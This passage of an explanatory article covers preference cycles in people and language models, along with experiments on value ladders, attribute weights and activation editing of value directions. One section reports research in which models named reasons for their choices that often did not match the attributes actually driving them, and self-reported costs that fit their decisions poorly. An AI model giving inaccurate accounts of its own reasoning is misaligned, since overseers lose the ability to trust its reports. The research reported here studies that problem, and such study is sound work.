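| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

A beats B by two steps in the first event and loses by one step in each of the other two. The same pattern holds for B against C and for C against A, with the two-step win in a different event each time. If a two-step gap counts for more than two one-step gaps, the student should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

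Cycles made up between 6 and 20 per cent of answers, depending on the triple. On average, 4 per cent of answers formed the cycle predicted for most students, and 6 per cent formed the reverse. In simulations of students who followed the theory but made mistakes at every stage, cycles always made up more than 25 per cent of answers, and about half in the more realistic versions. The low rate of cycles is therefore hard to explain by errors.

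The most likely explanation is that the measurements were based on the wrong theory. In the second stage, Baillon and colleagues found the point at which a student was indifferent between two gambles, and inferred from it that the student gave extra weight to large gaps. The same answers also fit prospect theory, in which people give distorted weights to probabilities but value each gamble on its own, so their choices form a ranking. Prospect theory predicted the students' choices in the triples better. Alternatively, the students may have changed their approach, because the measurements used gambles with two outcomes and the triples used gambles with three.

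### Testing the rule before looking for cycles

A rule that predicts cycles usually also predicts other things, which can be easier to check. In *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, Birnbaum (2010) derived several such predictions from threshold rules and tested them on students choosing between gambles.

A threshold rule settles each choice on a single attribute, so small advantages on different attributes never add up. One prediction is therefore that two changes can't reverse a choice together if neither is large enough to reverse it alone. To test this, Birnbaum offered 242 students a risky gamble and a safer one, then changed the odds, the lowest prizes, or both.

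| Risky gamble | Safe gamble | Chose the safe gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 11% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 33% |
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 22% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 79% |

Neither change alone led a majority to choose the safe gamble, but both together did. The pattern also appeared within individuals, with 99 students choosing the risky gamble in the first three rows and the safe one in the last. No version of the threshold rule predicts that combination. A mixture in which each student switches between such rules didn't fit the percentages either.

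If people compare gambles one attribute at a time, it also follows that a probability shared by both gambles should not affect their choice. Birnbaum asked 153 students to choose between a gamble paying $95 or $5 and one paying $55 or $20, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. When that chance was 1 per cent, 83 per cent took the safer gamble. When it was 99 per cent, only 17 per cent did.

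This result counts against both the smooth and threshold versions of attribute-wise comparison, at least when the attributes are odds and prizes. It doesn't rule out that a minority choose that way. Of the 58 students who gave the same pattern of answers in two rounds, 13 never switched between the two gambles.

Birnbaum also tested for cycles directly, using a 70 per cent chance of $100, a 78 per cent chance of $50 and an 85 per cent chance of $25. A published threshold rule, the priority heuristic, predicts a cycle among these gambles because it ignores differences in probability below 10 percentage points. But 84 per cent of 266 students preferred the chance of $100 to the chance of $25, and none of them showed the predicted cycle in both of two nearly identical versions. Birnbaum and Gutierrez had likewise found very few cycles with Tversky's gambles.

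These failures suggest that a designer should measure the threshold, since a value taken from a general theory may not fit the chooser. They also suggest checking that the rule correctly predicts choices unrelated to cycles, because a precise measurement of the wrong rule will produce the wrong triples. Birnbaum adds that an experimenter also needs the rival theory's numbers to find the choices on which the two theories clearly disagree. For a planned triple, this means using options that a weighted sum of the attributes would rank decisively.

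### Tversky's gambles given to language models

Song and colleagues tested the Llama models on five sets of gambles, three based on Tversky's and two from a later study of people. They wrote the odds as fractions or percentages and the prizes in three ways, and collected 60,000 single-token choices. The few violations of transitivity all came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions.

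This is weak evidence against competing criteria in these models. Tversky chose his steps for students who had to judge the odds from a disc, while the Llama models received exact numbers. A model might treat 7/24 and 8/24 as clearly different, or ignore much larger gaps, and Song and colleagues didn't measure which gaps the models ignore. In the second set of gambles, as Song and colleagues list it, the last two have winning chances of 10/24 and 11/24, where Tversky's had 14/24 and 16/24. The fourth gamble therefore has the same odds as the second but a smaller prize, so there is no trade-off between them.

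### Value ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, created new options specifically for language models. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property. Each original and its six variants form a seven-step "ladder". The accompanying slides show one about happiness. Its lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, the middle is being happy for ten minutes, and the top is a happiness more intense than any the person has ever felt.

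To check the ladders, Ajayi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 choose between the steps in pairs, put all seven steps in order, and judge whether each step changed only the intended property. They kept 100 of 146 ladders. The last check was lenient, since only nine ladders passed it outright and the 115 with inconclusive results remained eligible.

They then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. They ran each comparison 20 times, 10 in each order. If a model values the property consistently, its chance of choosing the ladder option over a given alternative should never fall as the option improves. Plotting that chance at each of a ladder's seven steps gives a curve, and each model produced 3,000 curves, one for every combination of ladder and alternative.

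Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves never fell. The share ranged from 10.1 per cent for a GLM-4.5 model that had not been trained to be an assistant to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Confusion about the ladders doesn't explain the failures, because models that compared two steps of the same ladder directly chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

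Reasoning before answering raised the score in five of the six models tested both ways:

| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Size mattered less. GPT-5.4 Mini outscored the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Nano with reasoning outscored the full model without it.

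A model can score high without being sensitive to the property, because a flat curve never falls. For example, a model passes if an alternative beats all seven steps every time. Claude Opus 4.6's average curves were quite flat, and with reasoning on, only 58 per cent of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest figure of the 16. Reasoning also made such trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of the benefit of reasoning may come from flatter curves.

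### Why a reversal on a ladder doesn't identify criteria

A reversal can complete a preference cycle. Suppose a model prefers ordinary happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to ordinary happiness. According to the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid showed this kind of reversal when it chose ordinary happiness over saving the alligator less often than it chose mild happiness over saving it.

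But many reversals are not cycles, so the 40.5 per cent of curves that fell is not a cycle rate. If mild happiness beats the alligator 90 per cent of the time and ordinary happiness beats it 85 per cent of the time, the curve falls, but the model still usually prefers both to the alligator. Its majority choices fit a ranking of ordinary happiness, then mild happiness, then the alligator. Such a reversal violates strong stochastic transitivity but not the weak version.

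The format could also cause some reversals. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so a fall from 100 to 50 per cent may mean only that a model rejected the better option whenever it was listed second.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures are not just noise, because they cluster by subject and noise would spread evenly. For models without reasoning, 68 per cent of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 38 per cent of those about personal freedom. But noise would also cluster if the steps in some subjects were closer together in value. The comparison also uses only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

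Even a reversal that survives every control provides little evidence about its cause, because the experimenter varied only one property and had no hypothesis about where the curve would fall. A criterion concerned with animals may have outweighed one concerned with happiness at that step, or a single evaluator may have responded oddly to one sentence. To tell which considerations are in conflict, the experimenter has to vary at least two of them and predict the result. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that varying only one property is a limitation and propose studying trade-offs between several properties next.

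### A recipe for a language model

Suppose an experimenter suspects that a model chooses between job candidates by weighing ability against experience, and that it gives large gaps in ability disproportionately more weight than small ones.

1. Choose the attributes. Give both of them numerical levels, raise one at a time, and check that the model's probability of choosing the improved candidate rises steadily. If it doesn't, as on many of the ladders, a later cycle may have nothing to do with the trade-off.

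2. Measure the trade-off rate. For an ability gap of d points, find the experience gap g(d) that makes the model equally likely to choose either candidate, averaged over both orders and several wordings. Then find g(2d), the experience gap that balances twice the ability gap. If the model uses a threshold, g will be close to zero for small gaps and then jump. Repeat the measurement at several points on the scale, since a 2-point gap may matter more among weak candidates than among strong ones.

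3. Set the steps. Let B have d points more ability than A and h points less experience, and let C differ from B in the same way. The model should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A if

   g(d) < h < g(2d) / 2.

The first inequality makes experience decide between neighbors, and the second makes ability decide between A and C. For the employer who counts an ability gap as 1.5 times its square, g(1) is 1.5 and g(2) is 6, so h must lie between 1.5 and 3. The original candidates differed by 2 points of experience, so they produced a cycle. If g(2d) is twice g(d), no value of h will work. If it is less than twice g(d), values of h between g(2d)/2 and g(d) should produce the reverse cycle.

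4. Add control triples. With h set to 1, the same employer should rank the candidates C, B, A, and with h set to 4, A, B, C. Include some controls just outside the range that predicts a cycle. Their closest choices will be about as close as those in triples just inside it, so noise should produce cycles in both at similar rates.

5. Fix the prediction. Before running the triples, write down which ones should cycle, in which direction, and what will count as success. A reasonable standard is that all three predicted choices exceed 50 per cent after averaging over order, in every wording. If the three probabilities also add up to more than 2, a mixture of rankings can't explain the cycle.

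6. Test on fresh items. Use new names, score ranges and wordings, and leave out every pair that went into the measurements. This does the job of Tversky's separate test sessions. Without it, a quirk of one prompt could shape the prediction and then appear to confirm it.

If a predicted cycle doesn't appear, the three choices show where the prediction went wrong. For example, if A beats C, the experimenter has probably overestimated how much the larger ability gap counts. Measuring g(2d) again with the new wording would show whether the trade-off rate has changed or the rule itself is wrong.

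## Changing how much an attribute counts

Planned triples test a hypothesis by changing the options. An experimenter can also keep the options fixed and change an attribute's salience, which is how much its wording, display or emphasis makes it count in the choice. If a cycle comes from two attributes that favor different options, making either attribute count enough should end the cycle and leave the options ranked by that attribute.

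### From one ranking to its opposite

The employer's candidates are A (ability 2, experience 6), B (ability 3, experience 4) and C (ability 4, experience 2). Between any two, the employer prefers the one with more ability if the ability gap exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the one with more experience. Lowering the threshold therefore makes ability count for more.

| Threshold | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
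|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | B | C | C | Ranking C, B, A |
| From 1 up to but not including 2 | A | B | C | Cycle |
| 2 or more | A | B | A | Ranking A, B, C |

Lowering the threshold from a high value gives one ranking, then a cycle, then the opposite ranking. The rule also predicts that the choice between A and C switches first, as the threshold falls below 2, and that the other two choices switch together as it falls below 1.

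This curve is much better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. A change that scrambled the choices at random would remove a cycle three times out of four. A chooser that flipped coins would show the predicted cycle before the change and some ranking afterwards in 9 per cent of experiments, but it would match all three rows of the table in only 1 in 512.

Comparing only the two ends would also fail to distinguish this employer from one who adds up weighted scores. If ability has weight w and experience has weight 1, candidates A, B and C score 2w + 6, 3w + 4 and 4w + 2. The ranking is A, B, C when w is below 2 and C, B, A when w is above 2. The second employer reaches the same two rankings as the first but never has a cycle in between.

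Differences between people provide a natural version of the sweep. Birnbaum and Gutierrez calculated that a threshold rule produces the predicted cycle in Tversky's gambles if the threshold is between 5 and 17 percentage points. With a smaller threshold, the rule ranks the gambles by their odds, and with a larger one, by their prizes. In their first study, 115 people answered all ten pairs the same way twice. Of these, 93 ranked the gambles by odds, 8 ranked them by prize, and only one made the cyclic choices that a 10-point threshold would produce. If these people used threshold rules, hardly any of them had a threshold between 5 and 17 points. More likely, most of them weighed odds and prizes together.

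### What the other explanations predict

Noise can roughly imitate the curve. If the employer who adds up scores also makes random errors, all three choices approach 50:50 near w = 2, and some cycles will appear there by chance. An experimenter who recorded only majorities might see a ranking, a few cycles and the opposite ranking. Choice probabilities can be used to distinguish these random errors from the threshold rule, which predicts three decisive choices in the middle of the sweep.

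A position bias can reproduce the curve more closely. Suppose the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, being listed first adds 1 to an option's log-odds, and the questions are always "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?". The majority choices then form the employer's cycle at every weight between 1.5 and 3. Below that range they form a ranking, and above it they form the opposite ranking. When the experimenter reverses the order within each question, the cycle runs the other way, at weights between 1 and 2.5. The sweep therefore needs to include each question in both orders at every setting.

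In a mixture of rankings, making ability more important might raise the share of answers that follow the ranking C, B, A. If the remaining answers follow A, B, C and neither ranking is noisy, all three choices cross 50:50 at the same point and no cycle appears. A cycle can appear if the ability ranking is noisy. With the noise levels used earlier, the cycle lasts while between 57 and 68 per cent of answers follow that ranking, but the favoured option in each pair is never chosen much more than 60 per cent of the time.

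A single evaluator that follows the threshold rule would produce the same curve, so the sweep can't show that each attribute has its own evaluator.

### Ways to change an attribute's importance

An experimenter can change a language model's threshold only by changing the prompt, and every such change alters something else.

The simplest method is to drop the ability scores from the prompt. However, the model may guess the missing scores from the candidates' experience, or treat a missing score as a bad sign. Equalising avoids this by giving every candidate the same ability score, but this creates new candidates. The model may weigh experience differently among three weak candidates than among three strong ones. Both methods go directly to one end of the sweep, so they give a before-and-after comparison rather than a curve.

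Moving ability to the top of each description may make it count for more, but it also moves experience closer to the model's answer. The effect could come from either change. The experimenter should try several attribute orders while balancing the candidates' order and labels.

Instructions can change an attribute's weight in finer steps, such as "ability matters slightly more than experience" and "ability matters much more than experience". But the model may follow the instruction as a new rule instead of adjusting a criterion it already had. The "you adore cheese" prompts changed a model's choices, though there was no evidence that cheese had affected its choices before.

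Replacing numbers with pictures can change what the chooser perceives. Birnbaum and Gutierrez found more cycles when they showed the odds as pie charts without percentages. People might have given small differences in odds less weight, or they might have failed to see them and valued each gamble in the ordinary way. To find out which, Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered a gamble paying $7.25 or $1.25 against a safer one paying $4.25 or $3.25. Both gambles had a 5 per cent chance of the higher prize in the first choice and a 95 per cent chance in the second.

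Someone who compares one attribute at a time should choose the same way in both cases, as in Birnbaum's test. Among the 37 people who met Tversky's screening rule for cycles, 26 consistently took the safer gamble at 5 per cent and the riskier one at 95 per cent. Most of the apparent threshold users were therefore combining odds with prizes, which supports the idea that they had misread the charts.

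### Testing which attribute drives a choice

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) used dropping and equalising to test which attributes affect language models' choices. They described pairs of drugs, policies or software options by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For the drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute. The model had to pick an option and name the attribute that mattered most.

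They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in two versions that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. For each subject, they fitted a formula to the model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones. Each problem appeared in four prompts, which combined two attribute orders with both positions of the options, and the model answered each prompt three times. The formula was

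log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Here d₁ is the number of levels by which A leads B on the first attribute, from −2 to 2, and β₁ is that attribute's fitted weight. The constant β₀ measures any general tendency to choose the option labelled A.

An attribute's contribution to the choice is its weight multiplied by its gap. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety 0.8, and drug A is one level worse on efficacy but two levels better on safety. The contributions are −1.0 and +1.6, so the formula predicts that A will be chosen. Safety is the inferred driver of this choice, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

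The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on the new problems, compared with 69.2 per cent for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. Freedman and Toni also replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named this attribute as most important in at most 0.3 per cent of answers, and according to the formula it drove the choice in at most 1.6 per cent, so the models were clearly not choosing attributes at random.

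But the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two contributions were nearly equal (42 per cent of cases) than when the gap between them was widest (11 per cent).

To test whether the stated or the inferred driver was the better guide to a model's choice, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the two differed. They removed each driver in turn by setting that attribute to medium for both options. The cases came from GPT-5-mini choosing drugs, Qwen3 choosing policies and Ministral choosing software.

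| Intervention | Choice changed after removing the inferred driver | Choice changed after removing the stated driver |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Equalise | 59.6% | 30.6% |

Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models don't always repeat their answers. That variation should affect both columns about equally, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. The inferred driver was the better predictor of what would change the choice, although removing it left the choice unchanged about 40 per cent of the time.

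Leaving aside any effect of the labels, the fitted formula is a weighted sum, so it can't produce a cycle. Freedman and Toni also tried a version in which a two-level gap could count for more or less than twice a one-level gap, a flexibility that allows cycles. This raised the share of correct predictions only from 80.39 to 80.45 per cent. The result is little evidence of the nonlinear difference functions that produce cycles, but a three-level scale is coarse and the experiment included no planned triples.

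### Why a model's own account isn't enough

Freedman and Toni's removals show that asking a model which criteria it uses, though easier, is often a poor guide to which attribute will change its choice. The model's answers are also less stable than its choices. In a further test, GPT-5-mini chose between hospital security plans with six attributes. Equalising one attribute across the plans changed its choice in 9 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the attribute, but changed the reason it gave in 17 to 43 per cent.

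Even an accurate account may not be detailed enough to predict a cycle. Tversky's employer could truthfully report that ability matters far more than experience, yet experience decides two of the three choices. To predict the cycle, we would need to know how large an ability gap must be before it outweighs experience, and the employer might never have worked that out. A model's account is still useful for choosing which attributes to test.

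### Prompts that change goals or beliefs

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences fitted to a model's choices can predict how it will respond to a new prompt. They gave descriptions of patients in four areas of medicine to GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability p that the patient had a condition and decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

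They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. If a false positive costs c_FP, a false negative c_FN and deferral c_D, the expected costs are

- diagnose: (1 − p) · c_FP
- rule out: p · c_FN
- defer: c_D.

The fitted model assumes that an option is more likely to be chosen as its expected loss falls. Only the ratios between losses can be interpreted. For example, if the loss from a false negative is four times the loss from a false positive, diagnosing has a lower expected loss than ruling out when p is above 20 per cent.

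Some prompts then told the model which costs to use. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each prompt would reduce the total cost of the model's decisions, assuming that the model adopted the new costs and kept its old beliefs. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs refitted to the decisions made after the prompt. Because the refitting used the same decisions being predicted, the second figure doesn't measure forecasting accuracy, but it does suggest that most of the error in the forecast arose because the models adopted the stated costs imperfectly. Some models shifted too little, some too much, and some in the wrong direction.

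The effects of prompts that supplied the correct probability were harder to predict. If such a prompt changed only the model's beliefs, the old fitted costs should have predicted its effect, but the correlation was −0.26. Refitting the costs as well raised it to 0.75. The models behaved as if the cost of deferring had increased, although the prompts contained no information about costs.

An instruction to double the importance of ability may therefore not double its weight, and may also change how the model treats experience. At each step of a sweep, the experimenter should use separate pairs of candidates to measure how much experience makes up for a given gap in ability. Plotting the results against this measured trade-off, rather than the instruction's wording, shows whether the cycle begins and ends where the rule predicts.

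Yamin and colleagues also asked the models for the costs directly. These self-reported costs matched between 24 and 58 per cent of each model's decisions, while the fitted costs matched between 61 and 82 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the self-reports because the question asked what the costs "should be", and a model might recommend one policy while following another.

### A display effect with two explanations

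A dispute in economics shows how hard it can be to interpret a cycle that changes with the display. In earlier experiments, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had found cycles among gambles like these:

- A: a 30 per cent chance of £18
- B: a 60 per cent chance of £8
- C: £4 for certain.

The most common cycle was B over A, C over B, and A over C. Regret theory predicts this cycle by assuming that people compare what two gambles pay on each lottery ticket and give extra weight to large differences. Under the theory, how people judge a gamble depends on which gamble it is paired with.

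But the way the experimenters displayed the gambles could also explain the cycle. They showed each pair as a table with a column for each range of ticket numbers. B's £8 prize appeared in two columns (tickets 1–30 and 31–60) when B was paired with A, but in one column (tickets 1–60) when B was paired with C. If people give more weight to a prize they see twice, B looks better against A than against C. Someone who valued each gamble separately could then produce the whole cycle by ranking the split version of B first, then A, then C, then the unsplit version of B.

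Economists call this effect event-splitting, and it can be large. *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects* (Starmer and Sugden, 1993) reports that it explained most of an earlier result credited to regret. *Risky decision making* (Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, 2016) describes a choice in which about 70 per cent of students turned down the better gamble, which gave at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. When the experimenters split the prizes so that the two gambles lined up, only about 10 per cent turned it down.

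In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, Starmer and Sugden (1998) found that event-splitting did not cause the cycles. They also found fewer cycles when they described the options separately than when they used tables, which fits the idea that tables encourage people to compare payoffs column by column.

Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, objected that different groups of people had seen each display. For one set of gambles, two groups had answered the same question differently. A difference between the groups could have hidden an effect of splitting, and splitting could also explain many of the differences between the tables and the separate descriptions.

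Humphrey therefore gave every version to the same 80 people. He drew each gamble as a separate strip and varied only how often the prizes appeared. In one version, he split B's prize when B was paired with A but not when it was paired with C, as in the original experiments. In another he split it in both questions, and in a third he split no prizes. He used three sets of gambles, mixed the questions in random order, and paid each person according to one of their choices.

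| Gambles | B split against A only | B split in both questions | No splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 (the gambles above) | 13.8% | 16.3% | 8.8% |
| Set 2 (larger prizes) | 17.5% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| Set 3 (no certain option) | 17.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

The table gives the share of people who showed the predicted cycle. The cycles persisted in the last two columns, where they should have disappeared if splitting had caused them. The share showing the opposite cycle never exceeded 2.5 per cent. Humphrey also ran 21 tests for splitting effects on individual questions, and only two were significant. Across the three sets, there were 39 predicted cycles with the original splitting and 27 and 24 in the other versions, so splitting may have added some cycles without being necessary for cycles to occur.

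Humphrey concluded that the best explanation for the results was that people compared payoffs on the same tickets, which the display made easier. He was less sure that regret was the reason, because people often wouldn't learn what the gamble they turned down would have paid.

His experiment removed one rival explanation, but Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, point out that unequal error rates could also explain why one cycle was so much more common than its opposite. In one of the earlier experiments, 46 of 200 people showed the predicted cycle and nobody showed the reverse. Birnbaum and Schmidt could fit those figures perfectly without any true cycles, using error rates of 1, 9 and 31 per cent on the three choices. Humphrey repeated two of his triples and found similar cycle rates, but stable error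 rates would produce that result too.

Birnbaum and Schmidt therefore checked whether the same people repeated the cycle. They used the same three columns in every question so that splitting would not differ. Among 314 American students, 8 per cent showed the regret cycle in one round and 7 per cent in the other, but only 0.6 per cent showed it in both. Among 103 German students, 2 per cent repeated it with prizes of $18, $8 and $4. So most of the cycles in these samples were probably errors.

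The same ambiguity would arise if an experimenter tried to give ability more weight by printing it as two test scores. The model's choices might then change because ability had become more important, or because any attribute gains weight when it takes up two lines. Splitting experience in the same way, with the same model and candidates, would help separate the two effects. Repeating the questions in different words would then show whether the cycle was stable.

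## Removing or strengthening a criterion inside the network

A prompt that makes experience matter less also changes the model's input. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the wording of the three questions fixed and editing the model's activations while it chooses. Only this kind of internal intervention could distinguish the hiring machine with two evaluators from the one with a single evaluator.

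No published study appears to have removed a criterion from a language model and counted preference cycles before and after, though two come fairly close. Chawla and colleagues recovered several rankings behind models' cyclic choices, but used only the models' answers. Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity and also fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion. The model's choices then closely matched that degree, but they didn't try to remove a criterion. For now, the method has to come from experiments on ratings, single choices and mazes.

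### Finding a direction for a criterion

The experimenter begins with a contrast set, which is two groups of texts that differ in one property. For experience, one group could describe veterans and the other novices. The simplest direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations at a given layer:

d = mean(h for veterans) − mean(h for novices), and v = d / ‖d‖.

Here h is the list of activations, and dividing d by its length gives a direction v of length 1. The experimenter can also train a linear probe to predict experience from the activations and use the probe's weights as the direction.

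The three candidates in the cycle would make a poor contrast set, because each extra point of ability comes with two fewer points of experience. A direction fitted to them would track more experience and less ability together, and removing it would remove both criteria. A better set has equal numbers of candidates with each of the four combinations of high or low ability and high or low experience, described in varied wording.

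In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) built a difference-of-means direction for each of three kinds of value. For moral value, they contrasted 48 sentences about good actions with 48 about bad ones. For grammatical value, they contrasted correct sentences with incorrect ones, and for economic value, expensive objects with cheap ones, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg.

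They then validated each direction on new material. They compared the moral direction with human ratings of 464 scenarios, the grammatical direction with fresh pairs of sentences, and the economic direction with the retail prices of other objects. The economic direction's correlation with price was 0.77 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.78 in Gemma-2 9B and 0.49 in Mistral-Small 24B. None of the directions correlated significantly with unrelated properties, such as the size of animals or the temperature of US states.

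Passing this test doesn't show that the model uses the direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers sometimes justify a claim about control by showing that a property can be decoded.

### Four ways to edit the activations

The component of h along v is the number h·v. The four standard edits are:

- ablation: h ← h − (h·v)v
- double ablation: h ← h − 2(h·v)v
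- steering: h ← h + αv
- activation patching: h(x) ← h(x′).

In the last line, x is the prompt the model is answering and x′ is a second prompt. The experimenter runs the network on x′, saves its activations at one layer and position, and pastes them into the run on x.

Suppose h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), so h·v is 2. Ablation turns h into (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of 0 along v. Double ablation gives (−0.4, −2.2), with a component of −2. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), with a component of 5.

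Double ablation reverses the component rather than removing it, despite its name. If veterans have a component of 2 and novices −2, ablation moves both groups to 0, and double ablation swaps them. If the groups instead lie at 12 and 8, both edits push the activations far outside their normal range. Experimenters can avoid this by measuring the component from its average value, 10 in this example, instead of from zero.

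Steering has a different limitation. If the experimenter adds the same αv to both candidates, the gap in experience between them stays the same. To make experience count for more, the experimenter has to stretch the gap:

h ← h + (k − 1)(h·v)v.

Setting k to 0 gives ablation, −1 gives double ablation, and 2 doubles the gap. Steering only one candidate is more like giving that candidate extra experience.

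Patching can show which activations carry the effect of experience. Suppose prompt x compares A with B, and x′ is the same prompt with A's experience lowered from 6 to 2. The experimenter copies the activations for A's description from the model's run on x′ into its run on x. If the choice moves from A to B, as it would on x′, those activations carried the effect.

What a patch transfers depends on where the experimenter applies it. Gilg and colleagues patched the token that ends the user's message in Gemma-3-27B, using activations from a second prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. In one set of trials, about 84 per cent of choices flipped. But 31 per cent flipped even when the receiving prompt contained two entirely different tasks. In those cases, the patch must have carried something like "choose the first slot", which is unrelated to the value of either task.

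### What each edit should do to the hiring cycle

Suppose the experimenter has found the right direction for each criterion and can change its strength. These edits should affect the additive employer, who counts an ability gap as 1.5 times its square, differently from the threshold employer, who ignores ability gaps of 1 point.

| Edit | Additive comparison | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cycle | Cycle |
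| Remove experience | C, B, A | C beats A; near-ties on A–B and B–C |
| Remove ability | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Double experience | A, B, C | Cycle |
| Double ability | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Reverse experience | C, B, A | C, B, A |

When one criterion is removed, the additive employer ranks by the one that remains. Removing experience leaves the threshold employer with no basis for choosing between A and B or between B and C. Under both rules, removing ability changes only the choice between A and C, because A already beat B and B already beat C on experience.

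The most useful prediction in the table is that the two removals change different pairs. A general disturbance might break the cycle at any pair, but it would be unlikely to reverse or level A–B and B–C when the experimenter removes experience, and reverse only A–C when the experimenter removes ability.

If its margins are log-odds, the additive employer chooses A over B 62 per cent of the time, B over C 62 per cent, and C over A 88 per cent. Removing experience changes these figures to 18, 18 and more than 99 per cent. Removing ability changes them to 88, 88 and 2 per cent. Either removal replaces the cycle with a consistent and decisive ranking.

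Double ablation is less informative here. It reverses experience, so the employer prefers the candidate with less of it, who in this triple is always the one with more ability. The ranking is therefore C, B, A under either rule, and would be even if ability played no part in the choice. Double ablation can show that experience matters, but the remaining ranking isn't evidence of a second criterion.

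### Reversing moral value changes economic judgments

Cho and colleagues' main experiment is the clearest demonstration so far that a language model can have separate directions for different kinds of value. They started with 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, and wrote two sets of 68 sentences, with four versions of each action per set. In one set, the versions had progressively more grammatical errors. In the other, each version mentioned an irrelevant object with a different price. For example, a kidney donor noticed a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

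People's moral and grammar ratings of the first set were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but several models mixed the two. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a correct sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29. Its economic ratings correlated at 0.73 with morality and at most 0.30 with price.

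The researchers then intervened while the models gave their ratings. Ordinary ablation of a direction didn't reliably affect even the ratings for the same criterion, so they used double ablation, one layer at a time. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, double ablation of the moral direction lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Double ablation of the grammatical direction also made grammar ratings less accurate. The economic direction had no consistent effect on economic ratings, perhaps because those ratings were already poor.

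Reversing the moral direction also raised the correlation between Qwen's economic ratings and price, from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings improved too, though the size of the effect varied across layers. Ratings of animal size and other control properties did not change. The other two models showed similar patterns.

These results suggest that an experimenter can weaken one kind of value and leave another working. They also suggest that the moral direction carried only part of the model's moral judgment. Reversing the direction lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and human opinion from 0.92 to 0.68, so the ratings still followed human opinion fairly well. If the direction had carried all of the model's moral judgment, the correlation should have fallen to near −0.92.

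The improvement in economic ratings supports the same conclusion. Suppose a rating equals the effect of price plus m times the effect of morality, and the two are unrelated, as they are in these sentences. Changing +m to −m would leave the rating just as inaccurate. For the rating to improve, the moral influence has to shrink. If the direction carries a share f of that influence, double ablation leaves

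(1 − 2f)m.

Double ablation leaves a moral influence of (1 − 2f)m, which is zero when f is one half. It may have helped because the reversed half of the moral influence cancelled the half that reached the rating by another route. Ordinary ablation would change the influence less, leaving (1 − f)m, which could be why it was unreliable.

The experiment didn't test for preference cycles and couldn't have found any, because the models gave each sentence a number and numbers always form a ranking. The models also didn't have to give up one kind of value to get more of another. A study of cycles would need to make the same edits while the model compares two options that trade morality against price.

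### Pain, pleasure and a choice between two numbers

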